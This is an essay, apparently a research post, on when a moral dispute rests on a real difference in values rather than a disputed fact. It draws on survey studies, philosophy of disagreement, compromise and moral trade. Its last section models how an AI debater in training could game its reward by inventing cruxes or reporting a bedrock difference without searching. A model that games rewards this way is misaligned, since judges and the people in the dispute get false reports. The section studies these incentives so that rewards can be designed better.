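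Their analysis is weaker evidence of a crux than it seems. In version 2, Ben would probably want tighter restrictions the more pressure he expected, so his views would correlate with perceived harm, as the absolutists' did. But he would still oppose the law if there were no pressure at all. Such a correlation shows that harm matters to someone, but not that they would change their verdict if they learned there was none.

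The people identified by the survey question may also have included some with cruxes of another kind. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence*, points out that people can have fact-based reasons that don't depend on the size of the risks and benefits. They may object that shoppers can't tell what they are eating, that large companies take the benefits while small farmers bear the risks, or that industry controls the decisions. A person with the first objection might accept modified food if it were clearly labeled. Scott and colleagues had already addressed part of this, noting that people also oppose crops that non-profit groups develop for poor countries, so dislike of corporations can't be the whole explanation.

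Hicks also complained that nobody had asked supporters the same questions. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) surveyed 636 Germans, including both opponents and supporters. Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 out of three absolutist statements. Supporters agreed with 1.42 of three matching ones, such as that engineered crops should be legal however great the risks and small the benefits. Hardly anyone can value genetic engineering enough for its own sake to accept any amount of harm for it, so the supporters' answers suggest that people use these statements to express how sure they are. The opponents' answers fit this too, since strong opponents agreed with an average of 2.65 statements and moderate opponents with 1.97. Supporters showed no such pattern, though only 14 were strong supporters.

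Researchers have also argued about which emotion is involved. *What lies beneath?* (Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman, 2017) confirmed that easily disgusted people are more likely to want absolute restrictions, but attributed this to fear, particularly a tendency to feel creeped out by things that are strange or slightly off. *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear* (Inbar and Scott, 2018) called that conclusion premature, arguing that the new disgust measures were unsound. *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues, 2018) defended the measures. Settling this would help someone looking for a crux only a little, because fear may be a response to a danger that evidence could rule out, but it can also persist despite every reassurance.

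### Asking the same people again

If the survey answers are empty, better questions should change them. Royzman also worked on five studies that tested this, published in 2019 as *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*. Most of the apparent absolutists had either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't validly answer it, the proportion of absolutists fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which the food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

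This is the strongest evidence that "nothing would change my mind" is often false. Its one weakness is that the result depends on who the screening removed. Suppose an answer counts as valid only if the person can accept, for the sake of argument, that the food is safe. Some who fail will be confused, but others may refuse because they think the question misses the point, and these are the people most likely to have a bedrock objection.

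One of the original researchers has moved some way towards the critics. Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, surveyed 3,025 Germans. A large majority of opponents and a substantial minority of supporters said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their views, but their answers to further questions often didn't fit an unconditional ban or unconditional permission. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that such statements express a strong moral belief and should not be read as a literal choice of policy. The two sides now disagree mainly about what to call these people. The 2025 survey still describes most opponents as insensitive to consequences, but with the qualifier that they *profess* to be.

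Arguments have had mixed success in changing absolutists' minds. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues asked 355 people to rate ten arguments for genetic modification, including that it could prevent blindness and hunger among the world's poor. Of those asked about absolutism before seeing the arguments, 35% were absolutists, compared with 29% of those asked afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a fall of 15 points.

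In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that 9% to 31% of absolutists changed their minds, depending on the counterargument. According to the talk's full title, the opposition "responds specifically to moral countering". If so, many absolutists were right that facts about risks and benefits would not move them, but they had a moral crux. For example, someone who opposes modified food as unnatural might give up the objection after considering how unnatural ordinary farming is.

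### Testing a principle with counterexamples

The survey questions came from research on *protected values*, values that people say they would never trade for anything, especially money. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the idea in 1997. Examples are "do not cause the extinction of a species" and the view that nobody should buy or sell human organs, even if a market would leave people better off on average. According to Scott and colleagues, people treat these values differently from their other values. They apply them to everyone, react to violations with anger or disgust, and are more prone to *omission bias*, judging a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

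Psychologists usually class omission bias as an error. Ben would disagree, because he thinks helping a patient to die is morally different from failing to prevent a death. A judge who treated his view as a correctable mistake would already have taken Ana's side.

In a 2000 paper, Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values. They asked people to think of cases in which the benefits of breaking the rule would justify doing so. Many people then stopped claiming that the value was absolute. People were also willing to make trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit. People often break such rules in daily life too. Scott and colleagues note that many packaged foods in the United States contain genetically modified corn or soy, so many absolute opponents of genetic modification probably eat them, perhaps without knowing.

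Counterexamples are a good test of whether a value is absolute, but a bedrock value difference does not require an absolute value. Suppose Ben admits that he would let a doctor end one life if this would save a million others. His principle has limits, but no such choice will arise under the assisted dying law, and he may still oppose assisted dying in every situation that could realistically occur. A judge who counted his concession as a crux would wrongly reject a correct report that the difference is bedrock.

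To avoid this mistake, a mediator should keep the counterexamples close to the dispute. The mediator might ask Ben about a patient with hours to live whose pain no drug can relieve, and then change one detail at a time. If he accepts help for that patient, the law's exact conditions may matter to him more than he thought. If he refuses in each case and can explain why, his answers give the judge better evidence than his original statement did.

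### Checking whether the stated reasons matter

Another test is to remove a person's stated reasons and see whether the verdict changes. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy did this in an unpublished study from 2000. They told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent, with contraception and in secret. Most said this was wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects, which the story had ruled out. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many kept their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*.

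If the story removes every reason a person has for condemning the couple, and the person still condemns them, then those reasons were not cruxes. Critics doubt that the story removes them all. In 2015, Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued that many participants don't believe the couple will come to no harm. A participant who doesn't believe this and still condemns the couple is relying on a reason that the interviewer thinks is gone. Gray and Schein similarly hold that people automatically see harm even in acts that an experimenter describes as harmless.

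Dumbfounding would not prove a bedrock difference in any case. A person who says "I don't know why, it's just wrong" may be expressing a basic value, but may also have an unstated crux or have learned a sensible rule without the reason for it. The test is better at revealing a crux than at ruling one out. If Ben stops opposing the law once he accepts that patients will not come under pressure, then pressure was his crux, even if he had said otherwise.

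People may also adopt factual beliefs because they fit a moral verdict. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found that the more people considered an act immoral in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This was true of both imaginary dilemmas and real issues, and the correlation was stronger among people with stronger moral convictions and among those who said they knew more about the subject. Such correlations could arise because beliefs about consequences shape the verdict, so Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment in which people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't discuss its consequences, but they still changed readers' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

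This makes Gray and Schein's correlation harder to interpret. Perceived risk may predict opposition to modified food because fear of the risk causes the opposition, or because people who already oppose the food come to believe it is dangerous. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research that found the second pattern in attitudes to this technology.

It can also mislead anyone looking for cruxes. Suppose Ben opposes the law on principle and has come to believe, partly for that reason, that pressure would be common. If a study reassured him, he would still oppose the law and would probably find another danger to worry about. Pressure would nevertheless look like a double crux, because he and Ana disagree about it, he mentions it whenever they argue, and he may sincerely call it his reason. To test this, the mediator could ask him in advance how he would vote after each possible result, then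 compare his answer with what he says when a result arrives. One refusal to change would not be decisive, since he might have good reasons to distrust the study, but the case for a bedrock difference would be stronger if he kept his verdict after several factual objections had failed.

### Hostility between the parties

Some disputes persist because the people in them are enemies. In *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, Almagro (2024) argues that such hostility explains much of the political deadlock that philosophers such as Michael Lynch and Jeroen de Ridder attribute to deep disagreement. In what Almagro calls a *deep conflict*, each side accepts a story in which it is good and its suffering is the other side's fault. The parties may sincerely disagree about the subject, but the rivalry stops them from thinking about it together.

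He illustrates the difference with two philosophers, Royd and Amine, who disagree about whether Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work broke with his early work. Their disagreement is deep because they also disagree about how to decide this, but they can still learn from each other. Then Amine accuses Royd's group of blocking grants, Royd accuses Amine's group of ruining philosophy, and the discussion becomes useless, even though their standards of evidence haven't changed. A deep conflict can also occur without a deep disagreement. A divorcing couple may fight over $4,000 a month in support because each wants to punish the other, even though both know what the money is worth.

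Almagro argues that people can resolve deep disagreements when hostility is low, and cites Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, and Derek Black, who left the white nationalist movement. Both changed their views after talking with friends who disagreed with them. But these are only two cases, and people who had such friends and never changed don't become famous. Almagro presents no new data and claims only that hostility may explain some cases that others have misread. One could also object that a story about who is to blame is part of a person's worldview, which would make deep conflict one kind of deep disagreement. Almagro replies that people in polarised societies often accept the story only in the abstract, while their judgments about particular cases don't fit it.

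That reply suggests a way to detect hostility. A mediator can ask for a verdict on a specific patient before mentioning the law or its supporters, or describe a proposal without revealing who made it. If Ben's answer changes when he learns that Ana's party is behind the proposal, some of his opposition is to her party, and it would be at least premature to call the difference bedrock.

### Asking a model to name the cruxes

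An AI debater could search for the parties' cruxes and report a bedrock difference if it could think of none. The October 2026 study by Reber and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on this. Models predicted which factual questions would divide a set of forecasts. The researchers then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the questions on which they actually disagreed. The study covered 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 each.

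To compare the predicted questions with the discovered ones, the researchers drew up to 25 from each list, mixed them together and grouped those that were equivalent. For the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The two lists therefore overlapped less than they would have by chance, because they tended to concern different things. Before one game, a model listed free throws as possibly decisive, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

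Vague wording explains part of the basketball result. When the researchers asked for more specific questions, the gap between the real and shuffled figures shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points. Missing background information doesn't explain the result, since the model that made the predictions had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts.

Extracting questions from a single finished forecast worked better. The overlap was 18.8% for basketball, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and about chance level for Metaculus. Reber and colleagues conclude that comparing many forecasts is necessary when the stakes are high. However, they used the questions from that comparison as the standard for judging the other methods, so they did not test whether those questions were the right ones. They also counted every question equally. Two forecasts could differ on a question and still pick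 the same winner, so many of the questions may not be cruxes in the strict sense.

The study still suggests a check on whether a search has gone on long enough. For basketball, the number of distinct questions rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine and was still climbing, while for Metaculus it levelled off at about five. A debater could argue Ben's side many times, starting from different assumptions, and count the claims on which his verdict seemed to depend. If new claims kept appearing, it would be too early to report that he had no crux. If the count levelled off and none of the claims changed Ben's own answer when someone put them to him, the report would be more credible. Putting the claims to Ben is essential because the points on which a model's attempts differ may not be the ones on which Ben and Ana disagree.

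### How often a judge would be wrong

Nobody has tried these tests on moral disputes whose true source was already known, so their error rates are unknown. The food studies give a rough idea of how often people wrongly say that nothing would change their minds. A single counterargument changed the minds of 9% to 31% of absolutists. Most opponents would welcome the food in a world where it was safe and useful, and careful questioning left almost no absolutists. On this subject, at least about a tenth of such answers were false, and probably well over half. The rate may be lower for assisted dying, which people are more likely to have thought about and faced in their own families.

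No comparable figure exists for the opposite error, rejecting a true bedrock report. This can happen when someone makes a concession about a far-fetched case, when a screening question removes people who reject its premise, or when a judge mistakes a belief that follows from a moral verdict for the reason behind it. More probing will expose more false reports but also produce more of these mistakes.

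How far a judge can trust a report that nothing would change someone's mind also depends on how common bedrock differences are. The table uses made-up numbers for 100 disputes. It assumes that people make this report in every bedrock dispute and in two-thirds of the others. It also assumes that follow-up questions expose 90% of the false reports but wrongly overturn 20% of the true ones.

| | If 10 disputes are bedrock | If 40 disputes are bedrock |
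|---|---|---|
| True answers at first | 10 | 40 |
| False answers at first | 60 | 40 |
| Share that are true | 14% | 50% |
| True answers after follow-up | 8 | 32 |
| False answers after follow-up | 6 | 4 |
| Share that are true | 57% | 89% |

With the same questions and equally honest people, a report of a bedrock difference that holds up under follow-up questions is right only slightly more than half the time in one case and fairly reliable in the other. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for moral disputes in general, but a judge can still make a rough guess about a particular dispute. If informed people have argued over it for years and settled many of the factual questions, a remaining difference is more likely to be bedrock than a difference over a technology they have barely heard of.

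## Is a report of bedrock difference informative?

Suppose a debater correctly reports that Ana and Ben's dispute over the assisted dying law is a bedrock difference. A legislator who has to vote on the law learns that no further fact will bring Ana and Ben to agree, but she still doesn't know whether the law is right. People easily confuse information about the dispute with information about the moral question, because a debater who finds the crux of a factual disagreement often provides both.

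Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose 40% of disputes like this one are bedrock, and a debater reports a bedrock difference in 80% of those and in 10% of the others. In 100 disputes, the debater would make 32 true reports and 6 false ones, so a report raises the probability that a dispute is bedrock from 40% to 84% (32/38). If the debater makes no report, the probability falls to 13% (8/62). The table measures uncertainty by entropy, as the VOI formula does.

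| | How often | Probability that the dispute is bedrock | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debater answers | | 0.40 | 0.971 bits |
| After a bedrock report | 38% | 0.84 | 0.629 bits |
| After no report | 62% | 0.13 | 0.555 bits |
| Average after the answer | | | 0.583 bits |

On average, the debater's answer reduces uncertainty about whether the dispute is bedrock from 0.971 bits to 0.583, a reduction of about 0.39 bits, or 40%. The answer is evidence about whether the law is right only if bedrock disputes arise more often over good laws than over bad ones, or the reverse. Otherwise, if the legislator thought there was an even chance that the law was right, she should still think so.

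The 0.39 bits depend on the gap between the 80% rate of such reports in bedrock disputes and the 10% rate in others. People in a heated argument often say "we have different values" whatever the cause of their disagreement. If debaters said it in 80% of bedrock disputes and 70% of the others, hearing it would raise the probability of a bedrock dispute only from 0.4 to 0.43, and their answers would provide about 0.01 bits.

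### When to stop looking for a crux

Information is useful if it changes what someone should do. Suppose another month of looking for a crux would take 1 unit of effort. If there is a crux, the search has a 30% chance of finding it, and finding it would be worth 10 units. Before the debater answers, the chance that a crux exists is 60%, so the search has an expected benefit of 1.8 (0.6 × 0.3 × 10) and is worth the effort. After a bedrock report, the expected benefit is only about 0.5, and the parties would do better to stop. If the debater makes no such report, the expected benefit rises to 2.6.

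In the 6 of 38 disputes where the report is false, people would stop looking while there was still a crux to find. They might also never discover the mistake, since the best evidence against a false report is the crux itself. Björkholm argues that widespread deep disagreement can obstruct moral progress, and disagreements that people only believe to be deep could do the same.

But a report doesn't oblige anyone to stop searching. If finding the crux were worth 30 instead of 10, another month of searching would have an expected benefit of about 1.4 even after a report, so it would still be worth doing. A legislature deciding about assisted dying might reasonably keep looking longer than two friends would. People can also stop looking for a fact that would settle the dispute and still do other research. In version 2, a survey of pressure on patients wouldn't change Ana's or Ben's verdict, but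 it could show which safeguards the law would need.

### What to conclude from the other person's dissent

A bedrock report can change what Ben's opposition is evidence of. Suppose the legislator knows that Ben has spent years visiting hospices. She thinks there is an 80% chance he would oppose the law if pressure on patients were common, and 40% if it were rare. If she starts with a 50% probability that pressure is common, learning that he opposes the law should raise it to 67%. If she then learns that he would oppose the law whether pressure were common or rare, her probability should return to 50%.

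It is harder to say whether his opposition is evidence that the law is *wrong*. The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question, since they usually have peers who disagree with them. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the view against this objection. In Elga's version, you ask how likely you would have thought you were to be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement, before you worked through the disputed question. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a modest dinner bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The one who got $28 can favour her own answer, because she would have said in advance that an answer she found absurd was probably wrong.

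Elga considers two friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. To decide whether the other is a peer on this question, each has to set aside her own reasoning about abortion, but not her views on related questions, such as whether people have souls or whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. If she thinks her friend is wrong about most of these related questions, she has no reason to expect her friend to be right about abortion. With a multiplication problem, by contrast, she could judge her friend by past results and training, which don't depend on the disputed answer.

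On Elga's account, dissent can even make someone more confident. Suppose one friend is 60% confident that abortion is permissible and expects the other to be wrong about such questions 70% of the time. The other's dissent should then raise her confidence to about 78%. But the other friend can reason the same way, so both may end the conversation more confident than they were before.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, emphasizes independence more. Judging the other person's reliability by the disputed belief, or by your reasons for it, would beg the question. If those reasons are also disputed, you have to set aside whatever supports them too. The deeper the disagreement, the less you have left to judge either of you by. Vavova compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you on every other moral matter, one is a political opponent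 who disagrees with you on many, and the third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you on all of them. The first person's dissent should trouble you most and Clarisse's least, because you have good independent grounds for respecting the first person's moral judgment and none for respecting hers.

Nathan King objects that having no opinion about someone's reliability isn't enough to dismiss them, and that you also need a good reason to think you are more reliable. Vavova replies that this would lead to scepticism about everything. If someone disagreed with you about every subject, you would have no undisputed beliefs to use in showing that you were more reliable, so you would have to revise all your beliefs. She therefore holds that you must revise a belief only when you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right.

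Elga allows that when too much is in dispute, there may be no answer to how reliable you think the other person is. It would be like asking for your opinion of Jennifer Lopez, setting aside that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists. Kieran Setiya argues that there should then also be no answer to how confident you may be in your own view, which is hardly better than scepticism. Vavova replies that a theory of disagreement covers only one kind of evidence. When that theory doesn't settle what to believe, the other standards for rational belief still apply. She admits that carrying on as before can look like a kind of "epistemic narcissism."

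Ana and Ben's disagreement most resembles a case that Vavova finds much harder, in which friends agree on many moral matters but disagree about one, such as euthanasia. She thinks the friends should suspend judgment, but she expects such cases to be rare. Most apparent cases, she expects, will turn out either to rest on a non-moral question or to go so deep that the friends share less than they thought. A true report of bedrock difference rules out the first possibility. Before hearing it, Ana might have explained Ben's opposition by supposing that he was misinformed about pressure. Afterwards she can't, so his dissent should trouble her more if they share most of their other moral judgments, and less if they share few. If she is told only that their values differ, she can't tell which applies.

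Other philosophers doubt that the depth of a disagreement excuses people from reconsidering. *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023) argues that people need others' agreement to justify their confidence in many of their moral beliefs and, by symmetry, must let disagreement count against those beliefs. Sodoma (2023) notes that people seem to have reason to reconsider even when their disagreement is unresolved and their outlooks are so different that they struggle to understand each other.

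All of this assumes that Ana or Ben could be mistaken. If they differ only in how they weigh the same values, and no weighting is correct, their disagreement is not evidence that either is mistaken.

### Compromise, exemptions, votes and public justification

In version 1, Ana and Ben could sensibly wait for a study of pressure before the legislature votes. In version 2, waiting for the study would only postpone the disagreement, and they need a way to live with it. Knoll (2020), in *Deep Disagreements on Values, Justice, and Moral Issues*, considers consensus on such questions an unrealistic aim and recommends dialogue, bargaining, compromise, majority rule and toleration.

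In a *compromise*, each side accepts a policy it considers worse than its own. For example, the law might apply only to patients with a few weeks to live. In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, May (2005) distinguishes this from moral correction, in which someone adopts a new position because it is better. May imagines a politician, Jane, who already holds the best position on an issue. Persistent disagreement gives her no reason to correct her position, but the distribution of beliefs and power may give her a reason to compromise. Real politicians can't assume that they already hold the best position, so the debate about peers matters to them.

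Compromise works best when a policy comes in degrees. If Ben thinks every assisted death is a serious wrong, he may prefer a narrow law to a broad one because it would allow fewer of them, but he will still want to repeal the narrow one. Compromise can also be a mistake when there is a factual crux. In version 1, a law halfway between Ana's and Ben's proposals might be unsuitable whether pressure is common or rare.

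An *exemption* lets people who object to a practice stay out of it. The law could allow doctors to refuse to help patients die, which would help a doctor who mainly wants to avoid taking part in a killing. It would do little for Ben if he thinks nobody should take part. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes the same difference among vegetarians, some of whom care much more about not eating meat themselves than about persuading others to stop. Exemptions can also burden the people who want the service. If every doctor in a region refuses, patients there gain little from the law.

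*Voting* produces a decision even when nobody changes their mind. Knoll defends majority rule as peaceful and fair because it treats citizens as political equals. Knoll here follows the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that people will go on disagreeing in good faith about justice as well as policy, even after careful deliberation. But a simple majority vote gives mild and intense preferences the same weight, and a permanent minority may lose every time. The losing side may also keep fighting, since radical moral disagreements often outlast a vote, according to Lyreskog and colleagues.

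Public reason is the view that a government may use coercion only if it can justify this by principles that all citizens could reasonably accept. This requirement of *public justification* limits what the winning side of a dispute may do. Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, separates the question of whether coercion is legitimate from the question of whether disagreement should make people less confident. Ana could remain certain of her view and still think that the state needs a reason Ben could accept.

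This approach requires shared principles, which people may not have. Ana might argue that a ban coerces dying patients, so its supporters have to justify it. Ben might answer that the ban protects patients from being killed, and that protecting life is a principle everyone accepts. Each could then say that the other's position is not justified well enough. John Rawls hoped that citizens with different outlooks could agree on a political conception of justice. Knoll thinks this is unrealistic and, following the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, looks instead for agreement on fair procedures, such as hearing both sides.

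### Moral trade

A difference in moral views sometimes makes possible a trade that leaves both people better off by their own standards. Ord calls this *moral trade*. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. He thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small sacrifice, and she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

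Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control group. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both support. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. To each of them, the two original gifts together would then be worth only as much as a single $500 gift to their own side. Each should therefore prefer to see the $2,000 go to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side. Ana and Ben could likewise redirect their campaign donations to a hospice.

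Each person has to think a trade is better than what would happen without it. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together on one person's moral project, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. They could take turns each week, or toss a coin if there is only one chance. The person whose project they choose could also give money to the other's favourite charity.

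People already trade in some of these ways. Politicians support one another's bills, and in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A federal appeals court later ruled that the Constitution protects honest swaps in which no money changes hands. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to cancel opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

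Trust is the main practical difficulty. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, though receipts, regular checks or a deposit can help in many such trades. It is harder for her to know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway, and he may not know himself. If there was an even chance that he would have, her donations buy only half of what she thinks. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. And a trade that both parties welcome may make things worse by the standards of people who had no part in it.

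Some values also rule out some trades. Ben probably wouldn't support the law in return for more money for hospices if he thinks this would make him complicit in killing, but he might still agree to redirect his donation. A mediator would have to know what Ben values and which acts he refuses to take part in to find a trade he could accept.

Moral trade doesn't require a bedrock difference. Ana and Ben could also redirect their donations in version 1, since they support opposite sides. But a study might soon bring them to the same side, and then they would no longer need the agreement. If the dispute is bedrock, a long-term agreement makes more sense.

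### Whether the report lowers respect

A person who hears that an opponent has different basic values may conclude that the opponent is a bad person. In *Cognitive Peerhood, Epistemic Disdain, and Affective Polarisation*, Lavorerio (2023) argues that deep disagreements tend to produce a related danger, *epistemic disdain*, a low opinion of someone as a thinker, even when the parties begin with goodwill.

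One of her cases is Jed Smock, a preacher who toured American campuses in the 1970s while students heckled him. Smock meant to bear witness before God, but the students thought he was trying to persuade them and doing it badly, because he wouldn't argue for the authority of the Bible. He took their heckling as a sinner's defence against the truth, though they were defending a liberal and rationalist outlook. Each side saw the other's behaviour as further proof that its own view was right.

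Lavorerio also imagines a doctor and two parents who are unsure about vaccinating their child. The doctor assumes they lack information and explains the science. When they still hesitate, she decides that campaigners have brainwashed them. The parents wanted to know about the risk to their own child and think she isn't listening, so they become suspicious of the medical profession. Each side expected the other to respond to a certain kind of reason and took the lack of response as a sign of irrationality or bad faith.

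If Lavorerio is right, an accurate report could reduce disdain. A doctor who understood that the parents were making a personal decision about one child would have less reason to attribute their hesitation to brainwashing. But if someone told her only that the parents had "different values", she might conclude that they didn't care about other people's children. Lavorerio's evidence is one historical case and one invented case, so it can't show how often a report would help or make things worse.

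Knoll expects people who accept that some disagreements are deep to be less inclined to call their opponents ignorant or malicious. His argument for tolerating opposing views relies partly on scepticism about moral truth, which many people on both sides of such disputes would reject. But they don't need to be sceptics to respect each other. Ben can believe that Ana is objectively wrong and still recognise that she opposes him out of concern for people in pain.

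A long dialogue in Boston provides some real-world evidence. After a gunman attacked an abortion clinic in Brookline, Massachusetts, in December 1994, three leaders from each side of the abortion debate began to meet in secret. *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001), their joint newspaper article, describes nearly six years of meetings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What experience in your life most shaped your view about abortion?* (2022), one of the abortion opponents, Madeline McComish, had a breakthrough when she realised that "we were never going to agree" and that the purpose was to listen. The talks went on for years after that. Nicki Nichols Gamble, who led the state's Planned Parenthood organisation, said the women became friends.

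None of the six changed her mind about abortion. Frances Hogan, another of the opponents, said in the National Catholic Reporter's *Reducing angry rhetoric helped abortion dialogue* that there was no common ground, but that talking across the gap helped. So recognising a lasting moral difference doesn't have to end a conversation or make people think less of each other. But the six were volunteers with skilled facilitators, and McComish's breakthrough came after they had spent two years learning to trust one another. An AI debater that announced a bedrock difference after ten minutes might not have the same effect.

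People who set the central dispute aside may also find things they can settle. In the Dallas Morning News (2005), a participant described another series of meetings between supporters and opponents of abortion. The group produced a paper on adoption as a good alternative to abortion, and an anti-abortion activist and a clinic administrator co-wrote another on the acceptable limits of protests outside clinics. The participant acknowledged that the group's members already wanted to talk to the other side.

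### What an informative report contains

"We have different values" is true of almost any two people, and by itself it doesn't help anyone choose between an exemption and a trade. Suppose Ana and Ben's disagreement could come from one of four equally likely sources: the role of doctors, the value of life, the importance of choice, or what a society owes to people who depend on others. Learning which one it is would provide another 2 bits of information, five times as much as learning whether the dispute is bedrock provides on average.

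Laura Chasin, a facilitator in Boston, gave a more useful description of the abortion conflict. After listening to more than 200 people discuss it, she told the National Catholic Reporter that many of them differed over what truth is and how to discern it, what responsibility requires, and how to show care and respect. This suggests that the conflict is partly about evidence, not only values. She also found a wide range of views within each side, so a description of the two camps may not fit a particular pair of people.

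An informative report on version 2 of Ana and Ben's dispute might include the following:

| Part of the report | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ana gives most weight to relieving suffering. Ben thinks a doctor should not act in order to cause a patient's death. | Choose a compromise, exemption or trade that fits these values |
| Cases where their verdicts part | Both would let a patient refuse a ventilator, and both accept pain relief that may shorten life. They disagree once a doctor prescribes a lethal drug. | Look for arguments about the difference between these cases |
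| Facts they agree on | Palliative care fails some patients, and most patients who would ask to die understand the request. | Avoid commissioning more studies of these facts to settle the dispute |
| Facts still in dispute | They disagree about how common pressure would be, but neither would switch sides on learning the answer. | Use a study to improve safeguards, without expecting it to end the dispute |
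| Tests tried | Each predicted their vote after every possible survey result and kept to it when the results arrived. Ben gave the same verdict when he didn't know who had proposed the law. | Judge how far to trust the report, and suggest tests that nobody has tried |

The cases where their verdicts differ are especially useful because they give other people something to challenge. Here the obvious challenge is that prescribing a lethal drug is morally no different from switching off a ventilator, which could be a moral crux for Ben. The mediator should put this argument to him before making the report and record his answer, so that anyone who later thinks of a better argument knows where to reopen the discussion.

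A list of shared judgments also gives Ana the independent grounds that Vavova requires for taking Ben's dissent seriously.

A detailed report can still be wrong, and a capable AI model could invent values and cases that sound plausible. Ana and Ben can catch some of these errors, because each can say whether the report gets their values and verdicts right. They are less able to check the claim that they have no crux, since either may have a crux they haven't stated.

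## How should a reward treat a report of bedrock difference?

An AI debater in training tends to learn whatever earns the most reward, and it doesn't know in advance whether Ana and Ben's dispute is version 1 or version 2. Inventing a crux, or reporting a bedrock difference without looking for a crux, is easier than producing a useful bedrock report. The debater will therefore learn to produce useful reports only if those easier options earn less reward.

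Four possible rules show how rewards affect this choice. The numbers are only illustrative. A genuine crux earns a reward of 1, and searching for one subtracts 0.1, which might represent computing time or part of a word limit.

### Paying only for cruxes

Under the simplest rule, a debater earns 1 if the judge accepts the crux it names and 0 otherwise. In version 2, where every factual question has a VOI of zero, an honest debater reports that it found no crux and earns nothing. Suppose the judge accepts an invented crux with probability a. The average payments are:

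- Honest report of no crux: 0
- Invented crux: (a × 1) + ((1 − a) × 0) = a

Inventing a crux earns a higher expected reward than reporting a bedrock difference whenever a, the chance that the judge accepts an invented crux, is above zero. Even a judge who catches 99 out of 100 inventions gives the debater a reason to invent one.

A judge who accepts many invented cruxes also discourages debaters from looking for real ones. Let p be the chance that a search finds a real crux, and a the chance that the judge accepts an invented one. A debater that searches, and invents a crux if the search fails, earns p + (1 − p)a − 0.1, with the 0.1 subtracted for the search. A debater that invents a crux straight away earns a. Searching earns more only if p(1 − a) is more than 0.1. If the judge accepts 10% of invented cruxes, p has to be above about 0.11, but if the judge accepts 80%, p has to be above 0.5.

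*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for questions of fact. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. It recommends deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model about the penalty. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

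Deducting 9 points for a rejected crux would deter a debater from inventing any crux that the judge would accept less than 90% of the time. It would also deter a debater that was 80% sure of a genuine crux from naming it, because doing so would lose a point on average. In version 2, an honest debater could still score at most 0, which it could also score by doing nothing.

### A flat fee for a bedrock report

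Suppose a debater can also earn 0.5 by reporting a bedrock difference. In the harshest form of this rule, it has to choose between searching and reporting, and it gets nothing if a search fails:

- Search for a crux: p − 0.1
- Report a bedrock difference: 0.5

Searching has the higher expected reward only if p − 0.1 > 0.5, which means p > 0.6. In version 1, a debater with an even chance of finding the crux would give up and falsely report a bedrock difference.

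A fairer form of the rule lets the debater file the report after a failed search. A debater that searches then earns p + 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1, or 0.4 + 0.5p, which is more than it would earn by reporting without a search if p is above 0.2. But a debater that searches carefully and finds nothing still earns 0.4, while one that never looks earns 0.5 for the same report.

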